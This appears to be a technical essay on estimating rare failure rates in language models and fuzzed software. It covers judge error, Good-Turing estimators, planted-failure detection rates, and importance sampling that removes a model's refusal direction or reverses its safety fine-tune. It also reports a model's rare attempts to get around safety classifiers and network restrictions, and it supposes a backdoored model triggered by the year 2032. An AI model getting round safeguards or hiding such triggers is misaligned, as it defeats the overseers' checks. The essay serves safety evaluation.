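The increase from 32% to 43% could be real, or it could come from a change in the judge's errors. If the judge flagged 90% of real cases and 10% of the others for both models, the true rates would be about 28% for Opus 5 and 41% for Mythos 5.2. If it instead flagged 25% of the others for Mythos 5.2, perhaps because the newer model's internal workings were harder to interpret, the true rate would be about 28% for both. Checking a sample of transcripts from each model by hand would show which scenario is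 closer to the truth.

The way an auditor chooses scenarios can also bias a comparison between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each have a 10% chance of misbehaving in any of 1,000 scenarios. An auditor runs the old model once on each scenario and keeps the 100 or so in which it misbehaved. The new model will misbehave in about ten of these, which looks like a tenfold improvement. This is the optimizer's curse again. Rerunning the old model on the chosen scenarios removes the bias, because the old model will also misbehave in only about ten of them.

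A comparison is therefore reasonable if the tester does new runs of every model on the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts, and checks the judge's errors separately for each model. The conclusion then applies to those scenarios and that number of attempts. Testing is needed to establish whether it also holds in ordinary use, and the evidence is mixed. Models ranked in much the same order on Petri's staged scenarios as in ordinary chats, but results on OpenAI's hard prompts poorly predicted whether failure rates would rise or fall in real use.

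In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both kinds of result. On the automated audit, Opus 5 was the company's most aligned model so far, ahead of models including Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. The two results don't contradict each other, because the audit covers many more kinds of behaviour. But the monitoring gives no sign that Opus 5 did these things less often than Mythos 5, which a reader might have expected from the audit ranking alone.

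## How a search that finds nothing understates the remaining risk

A search can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 1% of ordinary requests, all of them about mixing medicines. A tester runs a guided search that starts from prompts about weapons and finds no failures in 10,000 attempts. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but the true rate is about 33 times that limit. A random sample of only 300 ordinary requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

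The rule doesn't apply here because the chance that a guided attempt finds a failure depends on which prompts the search has reached so far. If this search keeps rewriting its most promising prompts about weapons and never produces a question about medicines, it could run forever without finding the failure.

The rule can also overstate the remaining risk. When a search steers well towards failures, each attempt is much more likely to find one than a random draw is, so 10,000 attempts that find nothing may be stronger evidence of safety than the rule implies. The number of attempts alone doesn't show whether the rule's estimate is too high or too low.

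### Counting what has turned up only once

Software engineers face this problem in *fuzzing*, which is automated testing with huge numbers of inputs. A fuzzer typically starts with a few valid inputs, called *seeds*, makes random changes to them and runs the program on the altered inputs. After a billion tests without a crash, the engineer has to decide whether to stop.

Marcel Böhme's framework, *STADS* (2018), borrows a method from ecology for this decision. It treats each behaviour of the program as a species, and each test as a chance to observe some of them. Engineers usually define a behaviour by which parts of the program's code an input runs. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes, then says that the chance of the next test showing something new is about

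f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once.

To see why, suppose each test shows one behaviour, and imagine that any one of the n tests had come last. It would have shown something new only if its behaviour appears exactly once in the records. The share of such tests is f₁/n. If the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, their order makes no difference, so f₁/n is also a good estimate of the chance that the next test will show something new.

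The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates this with a simplified simulation of German naval messages, each encrypted with a three-letter key. The first 2,000 messages used 1,009 different keys, of which 802 appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

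If engineers count each bug as a separate behaviour, the first test to trigger a bug always shows a new behaviour. The chance that the next test reveals an unseen bug (the *residual risk*) therefore can't be higher than the chance that it shows any new behaviour (the *discovery probability*). For independent tests without a crash, the rule of three often gives a tighter upper limit on the residual risk. If 50 behaviours each appeared exactly once in a million tests, the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is 0.005%, while the rule of three gives a limit of 0.0003%. But the Good-Turing estimate also shows whether testing is still reaching new parts of the program, and engineers have tried to adapt it to guided search.

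Both figures describe the fuzzer's next input, so they estimate the failure rate in use only if the fuzzer's inputs resemble those of users. An engineer can still use them to help decide when to stop fuzzing.

### Adaptive bias

A *blackbox* fuzzer keeps the same seeds throughout, so its tests come from a fixed distribution. A *greybox* fuzzer, the most popular kind, records which code each input runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and later makes variants of it. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains that every new seed changes the distribution of inputs, and that the chance of triggering a particular bug rises as the campaign goes on. *Adaptive bias* is the error from applying a formula for independent draws to a search like this.

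*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially" understate the risk of a greybox campaign, although *STADS* had reported good estimates for the greybox fuzzer AFL in a preliminary study. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls to the highest acceptable risk might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down to that level.

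Suppose a fuzzer runs a million tests on a program without getting past its password check, and records five behaviours exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next test finds a new behaviour is five in a million, or 0.0005%. Then one input passes the check, and the fuzzer uses it as a seed. Half of the next inputs are variants of this seed, and one in 100 of these variants triggers a new behaviour, so the true chance is now 0.5%. After 1,000 more tests, the fuzzer has recorded about five more behaviours that occurred only once. The estimate is now 10/1,001,000, or about 0.001%, which is about 500 times too low because the million earlier tests are still in the denominator.

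The count of one-off behaviours can also be misleading. After the fuzzer saves an input as a seed, many variants of that input run the same code again, so a newly found behaviour soon stops being a one-off.

Böhme and colleagues introduced two kinds of corrected estimator. A *reset estimator* ignores everything the fuzzer saw before a recent seed arrived. A *mean local estimator* calculates a separate discovery probability for each seed, then averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each seed. Here is an invented example with three seeds, the third of which is the newest:

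| Seed | How often the fuzzer picks it | Variants tested | Behaviours seen once | Estimated chance of something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Second | 30% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Third | 10% | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The weighted average is 2.2%. Pooling all 11,100 tests would give at most 45/11,100, or 0.4%, because the first seed's many tests would dilute the discoveries from the other two.

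In experiments with the greybox fuzzer LibFuzzer, the mean local estimators performed best. Liyanage reports that the Good-Turing version almost never fell below the true discovery probability and varied the least. The researchers also showed that adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign goes on, under assumptions they consider realistic. Late estimates therefore describe the fuzzer more reliably, but the fuzzer may have stabilized only because it can't get past the next password check.

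Ecologists face a similar bias when they survey more thoroughly around each find. They correct it by dividing each find by the probability that the survey would include it, much as importance sampling weights each failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests developing similar corrections for search-based testing. Like importance sampling, such a correction can only reweight what the search has found.

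### A thousand new pieces of code at once

Even when tests are independent, the estimate can be wrong because pieces of code are connected. A single input may get past one condition and run 1,000 new pieces of code, each of which counts as a behaviour seen once. In an imaginary program from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), this happens on the hundredth test. The number of behaviours seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 tests gives an estimate of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

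One solution is to count tests instead of pieces of code. Only three of the 100 tests ran code that no other test ran, so the estimate is 3%.

They compared the two estimates on eight real programs using blackbox fuzzing. On the database program Sqlite3, the Good-Turing estimate was wrong by an average of 850% of the true value, and the new one by 14%. An engineer who wanted to stop once fewer than one test in 1,000 reached new code should have stopped after about six minutes. With the new estimate, the engineer would have stopped after seven minutes, and with the Good-Turing estimate, after almost six hours.

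Lee and Böhme also tested the corrected estimators in day-long greybox campaigns on the same eight programs, repeating each campaign 20 times. The table shows the typical error for five of the programs. The last column shows the error of the mean local estimator when it uses their new way of counting.

| Program | Reset | Mean local | Mean local, counting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 180 times too low | 28 times too high | 2.3 times too high |
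| Freetype2 | 310 times too low | 30 times too high | 10 times too high |
| Libxml2 | 100 times too low | 76 times too high | 15 times too high |
| Zlib | 8,500 times too low | 600 times too high | 600 times too high |
| Libpng | 29,000 times too low | 45 times too high | 42 times too high |

The mean local estimators err in the safer direction, because an estimate that is too high wastes testing time, while an engineer who trusts one that is too low may release a dangerous program. They run high partly because they assume that a seed the fuzzer hasn't tried yet has at least a 50% chance of producing something new. Lee and Böhme's formula for the reset estimator counts one-offs only since the latest seed but divides by all the tests in the campaign. If they calculated the estimates that way, the mismatch could explain part of the reset estimator's error.

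Most of the new code that a fuzzer reaches contains no bug, so even an accurate discovery probability is a loose upper bound on the residual risk. In blackbox tests of four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, Lee and Böhme's estimates of the discovery probability were about 40 to 350 times higher than the chance of finding a new bug, and the Good-Turing estimates were about 120 to 3,600 times higher.

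### Forecasts and known answers

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues forecast how quickly a fuzzing campaign will reach new code if it continues. They take a recent stretch of the campaign and shuffle its records. This leaves the total for each piece of code unchanged but removes any trend within the stretch, so they can apply the formula for independent draws. They repeat this for many stretches and plot the estimates on logarithmic scales. The estimates fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to make the forecast.

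Liyanage and colleagues ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of five programs. When they forecast half as far ahead as the campaign had already run, their error on four of the programs was at least ten times smaller than a standard ecology formula's, especially in campaigns longer than 50 hours. The standard formula, which ignores adaptive bias, predicted too few discoveries on all but one program. A longer stretch of the campaign contains more data but also more adaptive bias, so their method has to balance the two.

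It is harder to estimate how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. The true amount is unknown for most real programs, so the estimates are difficult to check. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, published by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues in February 2026, describes a plan to test 12 estimators on ten generated programs for which the true amount is known. They will run 30 campaigns of at least a week on each program.

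They also plan to test whether adaptive bias has worn off once the number of behaviours seen once falls to the number seen twice, as has been suggested. There is a proof that, from this point on, there are no more unseen behaviours than behaviours seen once, but it assumes that all behaviours are equally likely, and in real programs some are far rarer than others. The plan gives no results yet, so engineers can't rely on this sign.

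### What counts as new for a language model?

A fuzzer gets its list of behaviours from the program's code. Code coverage is little help with a language model, because the model runs much the same code to write a recipe as to write a bomb-making guide. Testers have to decide which replies count as the same behaviour, and there is no agreed method for this.

What counts as a new behaviour can determine the estimate. Suppose a search has produced 10,000 replies. If every different wording counts as a new behaviour, almost all the replies are one-offs and the Good-Turing estimate is close to 100%. If the tester sorts them into 20 broad types of harm, each of which appears many times, the estimate is zero. If the tester sorts them into several hundred topics, 30 of which appear once, it is 0.3%. Grouping by topic also makes the estimate a weaker guide to risk, because a dangerous reply on a familiar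 topic wouldn't count as new unless the judge recognised it as a failure.

*Assurances in Software Testing* suggests comparing predictions with what happens later in the same search, which would also work here. A tester who estimates that 0.3% of replies will fall into new groups can count how many of the next 10,000 do. If about 30 do, the estimate describes that search well, but the search may still be unable to reach other failures.

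Trained attackers tend to settle on a few kinds of failure, as Perez and colleagues' most successful attacker did with its questions about being invisible. When an attacker stops exploring and repeats itself, it produces few kinds of failure that appear only once, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind falls.

Testers can reward the attacker for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. Encouraging exploration seems to help, since Zymet and colleagues' more exploratory attacker succeeded less often but on a wider range of harmful requests.

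An attacker can earn a diversity reward with a single trick, by rewording it a hundred ways if the reward measures variety by wording, or by using it on a hundred topics if the reward measures variety by topic. An attacker that can write only in English also won't find a failure that appears only in Welsh, however varied its prompts are. Diversity rewards make each prompt depend on earlier ones, so the prompts still aren't independent draws and the rule of three still isn't valid.

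### When a failed search is good evidence

A guided search that finds no failures is some evidence that none exist. The strength of that evidence depends on the search's *detection rate*, d, the probability that it finds a failure of the relevant kind if there is one.

Testers can measure the detection rate, d, by planting failures. They might train 20 copies of a model to misbehave, each in different circumstances, and have people who don't know those circumstances run the search on each copy. If the search finds 18 of the 20 failures, the estimated detection rate is 90%.

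Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has a serious failure of this kind. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule changes that probability to

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

The numerator is the chance that a failure exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the total chance of finding nothing, assuming that the search never reports a failure that isn't there. For a tester who starts at 20%:

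| Detection rate | Probability of a failure after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

The result also lowers the expected failure rate. Suppose that such a failure, if it exists, would affect one in 100,000 requests. Before the search, the expected rate is 20% of that, or two per million. After a search with a 90% detection rate finds nothing, the expected rate falls to about 0.24 per million. But the search doesn't measure the one in 100,000 figure, which has to come from another source.

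A search's detection rate remains uncertain when it has been tested on only a few failures. If a search finds all of 20 planted failures, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is 86%. At that rate, a later search that finds nothing would reduce the tester's 20% to 3.4%. Uesato and colleagues' search found a fall in all five humanoid programs they tested. Real failures like these are a better test than planted ones, but with only five programs, the lower limit is 55%. At that rate, a search that finds nothing would reduce the tester's 20% only to 10%.

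The planted failures also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Meyer objected that planted software faults tend to be simple slips, and the same may be true of failures planted in language models. If the search finds 90% of planted failures but only 45% of real ones, finding nothing lowers the tester's probability that a failure exists from 20% to 12%, not to 2.4%.

Running the same search again may add little. If one run finds 90% of failures and misses the other 10% purely by chance, two runs will find 99%. If it misses them because the search never writes the right kind of prompt, two runs will still find 90%. Testers can check which case is closer by running the search twice on the same planted failures.

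An average detection rate can also hide where the remaining risk lies. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a failure that the search finds 95% of the time, and a separate 10% chance of one that it finds only 20% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the first probability falls to 0.6%, but the second falls only to 8.2%. Testers therefore need to plant several kinds of failure, including some in languages and subjects that the search wasn't designed for, and report a separate detection rate for each.

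## Whether reweighting works on language models

Testers can use a detection rate to judge how much an unsuccessful search means, but to estimate how often a model fails, they need to reweight the failures that a search finds. Reweighting has worked well for simulated cars and aircraft. It suits language models in one respect, because they write one token at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. A tester who can see those probabilities can calculate the exact importance weight of any reply.

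Reweighting is difficult on language models because failures can take so many forms. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, chooses each token from a list of 50,257, so it can produce about 10^47 different ten-token replies. A proposal distribution that makes some failures common may miss most of the others.

### Random inputs and tiny models

Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. They drew inputs at random from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. These target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. The reference rates used to check the estimates came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would contain only about four hits for a one-in-a-billion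 target.

They borrowed the idea behind GCG, the gradient-based search, but used the gradients to set probabilities so that they could calculate weights. One of their samplers picks each token x of the input independently, with a probability proportional to

r(x) × e^(g(x)/T),

where r(x) is the token's probability under the reference distribution, g(x) is the gradient's estimate of how much the token favours the target, and T controls how strongly the gradient counts. The other sampler changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change at random, by a rule that makes the weights calculable.

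They compared these samplers with two methods that don't search for inputs that trigger the target. Both record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for ordinary inputs. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each set of activations into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder to get n² combinations from n inputs.

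All four methods beat plain sampling. Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods, and of the extrapolation methods, quadratic logit decomposition beat the bell-curve method. The importance sampler that picks tokens independently tended to do better on the smaller models, and the other importance sampler on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

That ranking depended partly on how the methods were scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that the importance samplers often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and so estimated their rates as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first rescaled each method's estimates using the known true rates. Testers could not do this in practice, because the true rates are what they are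 trying to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite. If p is the true rate and e the estimate, the loss is the integral from p to e of

(t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt,

where ε is a tiny constant and α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the measure Wu and Hilton used. An estimate ten times too low then has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. With α = 1.5, the two losses are equal.

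They also introduce a new estimator that works entirely on activations:

1. It fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draws many samples from it.
2. It discards the samples that favour the target least and copies the rest.
3. It moves each copy slightly, using gradients to keep it close to typical activations.
4. It repeats this with a higher threshold each time, until the surviving samples all produce the target.

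The estimate is the product of each round's survival rate. If half the samples survive each round, 30 rounds are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. One weakness of the new method is that it estimates the failure rate for the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the real distribution in the extreme cases that matter.

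Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for this problem than those that use only its inputs and outputs. His example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a failure that random inputs from today would hardly ever trigger. But the evidence so far concerns single tokens in models with at most four layers, and even there, methods that searched for real inputs were competitive.

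### Steering the model away from refusal

The other estimators keep the prompt fixed and study the model's random replies. Angell and colleagues create their proposal by altering the model's activations while it writes. They find a "refusal direction" by taking the difference between the model's average activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones. Removing part of this direction makes the model more likely to comply.

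Removing more of it produces more harmful replies, but it also makes the altered model less like the original, so the weights vary more. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. Every token after the switch contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. They chose the best settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for all.

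To check the method, the researchers compared estimates from 1,000 weighted replies to each harmful request with estimates from 10,000 plain ones, on five models. Most of the estimates agreed. They report that reweighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 weighted replies were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 replies would have a 5% chance of including a failure that rare.

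The check is weakest for rare failures, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply has a 37% chance of producing none in 10,000 samples, and so of being left out. The exclusion also inflates the reference rates of the rare failures that remain. A request with a true rate of one in 50,000 is included only if at least one of its 10,000 samples is harmful, which makes its reference rate at least one in 10,000, five times the true rate.

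Some of their estimates are far lower. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion. For one of 25 rewordings of that request, it was 0.15%. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from exactly zero to 14%. Rewording clearly matters, since in a separate test with 100 plain replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. But an estimate of zero or five in a trillion could also mean that the altered model rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the original would give. It would take impractically many plain replies to tell whether this is the reason or the original model's chance of a harmful reply really is that low.

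They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made things up, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Reweighting was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial chatbots. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. As with any estimator, the judge's mistakes also affect the result.

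### Training a copy to fail

Yang and colleagues build their proposal by retraining a copy of the model. They can't simply reward the copy for failing, because at first it almost never does. Instead, they maximise

S − λR,

where S is a signal that rises as the copy gets closer to failing, R measures how far its token probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets the balance. With λ too low, the copy settles on a few easy failures and the estimate comes out far too low. With λ too high, it hardly ever fails. The program therefore adjusts λ during training, using the effective sample size, which still reflects only the failures seen so far.

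The signal can be broader than the failure, but it should not be narrower. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. A signal that rewards any delete command will also turn up harmless attempts by agents that lack the extra permissions, which wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A signal that rewards only one way of deleting data may leave the other ways almost unsampled.

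The researchers didn't test that example. In their main experiments, they checked whether a chosen token appeared anywhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion.

They chose these events because they could calculate the true rates precisely. At each step, the model gives the target token a probability, even if it picks another token. Adding up these probabilities until the target appears gives an unbiased estimate of its chance of appearing, so every ordinary reply provides some information about every token. For the rarest events, the reference rates had standard errors of about 1%. Estimating the rate of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by counting appearances would take about 100 billion replies.

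For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. But with 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2 Small, about one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of more than 16. That is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not from a one-in-100-million risk.

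Yang and colleagues also tried a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). The method repeatedly changes parts of a reply and favours changes that raise a score. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, perhaps because small changes are not enough to turn an ordinary reply into an isolated kind of failure.

The 800-fold gain is the largest reported for language models, but it was measured on an unusually convenient event, a missing token. The obvious signal for this event is the token's own probability, and a shortcut gives the event's rate without importance sampling. Harmful replies have neither advantage. Two smaller case studies also used events that depend only on which words appear. In one, several tokens had to appear in the same reply. In the other, a profanity classifier added up a score for each word.

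### Reversing a fine-tune

Reichherzer and colleagues begin with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. The difference between their token probabilities shows what the training suppressed, so exaggerating that difference in reverse should bring the failure back. For each token, they calculate

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − constant,

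where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = −1, this is the trained model, and at α = 0 it is the original. Above 0, it moves further and further away from the safety training.

Their main example is the secret-token check that Qwen3-8B learned to write more safely. The model fills in one line of a Python function that compares a user's token with the correct one. The obvious line is "expected == supplied". This comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker who measures the response time may work out the secret piece by piece. A *constant-time comparison* takes equally long wherever the difference is. Any plain comparison counts as a failure, and a simple program can recognise one.

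Failures in both versions were too rare to count without sampling many replies, so the researchers sampled 1,024 replies at each of four values of α between 3.0 and 4.5, where failures were common. The four failure rates lay roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The researchers extended the line down to α = 0 and α = −1, and both estimates came within a factor of about 2.5 of the true rates, which had taken about 87 times as many replies to measure directly. They admit that such an extrapolation would normally be reckless and that luck played some part, since the line already stopped fitting just above α = 4.5.

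They then found a way to draw the line from a single batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies. On a logarithmic scale, its slope is therefore the average slope for individual failing replies, which they can calculate from the two models' token probabilities. If the failure rate at α = a is P and the slope there is s, the estimate for another value b is

P × e^(s × (b − a)).

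At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies failed, so P is 12.1%.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model can write only two lines, one secure and one insecure, and each step in α multiplies the odds of the insecure line by e², or about 7.4. If the original model's odds are 124 to 900 at α = 4.5, its true failure rate is 17 per million. Suppose the trained model's true rate is 2.3 per million. The failure rate has begun to level off by α = 4.5, so the slope there is 1.76 instead of 2. Extrapolation therefore gives 44 and 7.7 per million, which are 2.6 and 3.3 times too high. Reweighting the same 124 failures would give nearly the right answer, because they are all the same line and so have the same weight.

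The researchers tested both approaches on 29 failure rates for short expressions like this one. Extrapolation was typically wrong by a factor of 1.36 and reweighting by a factor of 1.35. Using extra labelled samples to choose a separate proposal reduced reweighting's typical error to a factor of 1.19, but took about four times as many labelled replies.

They also tested 12 failure rates for complete functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows six of these rates. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so a perfect estimate would score 1.

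| Task | Failures per 100,000 | Failures also seen in amplified samples | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Reading YAML files, after 8 training steps | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Reading YAML files, after 9 training steps | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Choosing a key size | 9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
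| Handling text patterns | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

These results show under-coverage in a real language model. Reweighting was usually the better method when the amplified samples included nearly all of the target's failures, but its estimates could be wrong by a factor of 77 when the samples included few or none. In one case, a single rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high.

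The YAML task shows how this can happen. Some of the amplified failures used a function that can run malicious code hidden in a file. All the failures in the direct counts for the trained model used the safe function instead, but didn't catch the error it raises on a malicious file, so they failed the benchmark's security test without clearly being insecure. The safety training had largely replaced the first kind of failure with the second, and reversing the training brought back the first kind.

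Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated estimate and use reweighting as a cross-check. A large gap between the two is a useful warning, as with the later encryption model. But after nine training steps on the YAML task, the two estimates differed only threefold even though both were much too low.

Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The 41 exclude one task, because the method gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified replies fail. The researchers added that rule after collecting the task's direct counts. Without it, the method would have produced two more estimates, 11 and 71 times too high, and 37 of 43 would have been within a factor of three.

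In another test, they moved the proposal further from the safety training than their method recommended. Three steps beyond the recommended α, the typical reweighted estimate was wrong by a factor of only 1.33, but one was 283 times too low. A single piece of code had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at two steps but never appeared at three.

The method builds on one in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) that fits a line to several labelled batches. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line pattern is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. With the same number of labelled replies, a line fitted to four batches was typically off by a factor of 2.11, and the single-batch method by a factor of 1.35.

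Both need the full token probabilities of two versions of the model, which are available to developers for their own models and to anyone working with suitable open-weight models. The method also needs safety training that changed the rate of the failure in question, so it is better suited to checking whether a repair worked than to finding failures nobody has thought of. All 41 tests used short code completions from Qwen3-8B.

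### Copying the promising replies

Liu and colleagues generate many replies at once with the original model instead of building a proposal. They pause at intervals to sort the partial replies into groups, then copy some and drop others so that each group has about the same number. The resulting replies in each group share that group's total weight.

Suppose 100 partial stories each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them have begun to turn violent. The program makes 50 copies of those two and fills another 50 places from the other 98. The 50 violent copies share the original two stories' total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them end in a failure and no other story does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

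This estimate is unbiased however the program groups the replies, but poor grouping makes it vary more. A judge's score early in a reply is a poor predictor of how the reply will end, so Liu and colleagues first group replies by the model's activations and switch to the score later. Using activations requires access to the model's internals, but no training.

The method was tested on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, to find stories that a classifier rated as toxic. For one opening, the reference rate of such stories was 1.24 in 100,000. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the judge's score alone needed more than twice as many, and random grouping more than five times as many.

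The best grouping's average over 40 runs was 4.2% away from the reference rate, but the reference rate is itself imprecise. Only 13 of the about one million plain stories used to calculate it were toxic, so it could easily be wrong by a quarter or more. The estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the rate itself, so a single run could be far off.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers report smaller errors for their method than for Angell and colleagues' method with the same 1,024 samples. For a request about disinformation, the average estimates were 14% and 31% too low, respectively. But the failure rate was 2.6%, so 1,024 replies from the original model would have contained about 27 harmful ones and given a standard error of only 19% of that rate. The steered model in this comparison produced harmful replies 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the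 original, so steering had not made failures more common. The result doesn't show which method would be better for rare failures.

The more distinctive advantage is that testers can reuse the samples if they change what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they rescored their existing samples, the estimates from their best versions were within about 2% of the new rate. Two methods with proposals built for the old threshold gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals rarely sampled the milder stories that now counted as failures.

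### A lower limit from realistic prompts

All these methods try to estimate the rate itself, but a search can also provide a lower limit on it, which is easier to defend. In its entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the non-profit research lab Transluce describes a *propensity bound*, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a plain-language description. Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train attackers to write realistic prompts that elicit such replies, and has used them on open-weight models including Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5.

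A standard inequality shows how a search over prompts can yield such a limit. Let r(x) be the probability of prompt x under the reference distribution, q(x) its probability under the attacker, and p(x) the chance that it leads to the behaviour. Then the overall rate p satisfies

ln p ≥ average of ln p(x) − average of ln(q(x)/r(x)),

where both averages are over the attacker's prompts. The attacker gets a higher limit by writing prompts that work often, and a lower one by writing prompts that users would rarely send.

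In the earlier example of a chatbot with two failure regions, suppose an attacker finds only region A, which has a probability of one in a million, and writes prompts from it in the same proportions as real users. Every prompt causes a failure, so the first average is zero. Each prompt is a million times as common among the attacker's prompts as in real use, so the lower limit is one in a million. This limit is correct, though it would be ten times too low as an estimate of the overall rate.

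The limit can be very weak. If the attacker sometimes writes a prompt that never causes a failure, ln p(x) is minus infinity for that prompt and the limit falls to zero. A low limit is not evidence of safety, because the search may have been poor. The limit applies to real use only if r(x) resembles the prompts that users send, which may not be true when r(x) comes from a language model.

A developer could still use such a lower limit to decide against a release. If the highest acceptable failure rate is one in 10 million and a search proves that the rate is at least one in a million, the rate is too high regardless of what the search missed.

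### Rare events on small models

No one has yet shown that the estimators work on rare failures of large models. The table gives the rarest events for which each study could check its estimates against a reference rate.

| Study | Access needed | Rarest rate checked | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Weights | 1 in a billion | Up to four layers |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights, for retraining | 1 in a billion | Up to 2.6 billion parameters |
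| Liu and colleagues | Activations | 1 in 80,000 | 33 million parameters |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities of two versions | A few in 100,000 | 8 billion parameters |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Up to 14 billion parameters |

The one-in-a-billion events all concern whether particular tokens appear. The harmful replies are closer to what developers worry about, but researchers can check how often they occur only by counting, so they have studied fairly common ones. Failures that are both realistic and extremely rare are the most important and the hardest to check.

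None of the studies estimated how often an agent with access to real tools does something destructive. The length of an agent's output is enough to make this harder to estimate. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's e^D rule, a mismatch averaging 0.001 per token hardly matters for a 50-token reply, but for an agent that writes 10,000 tokens, the tester needs about 22,000 draws, each a complete task.

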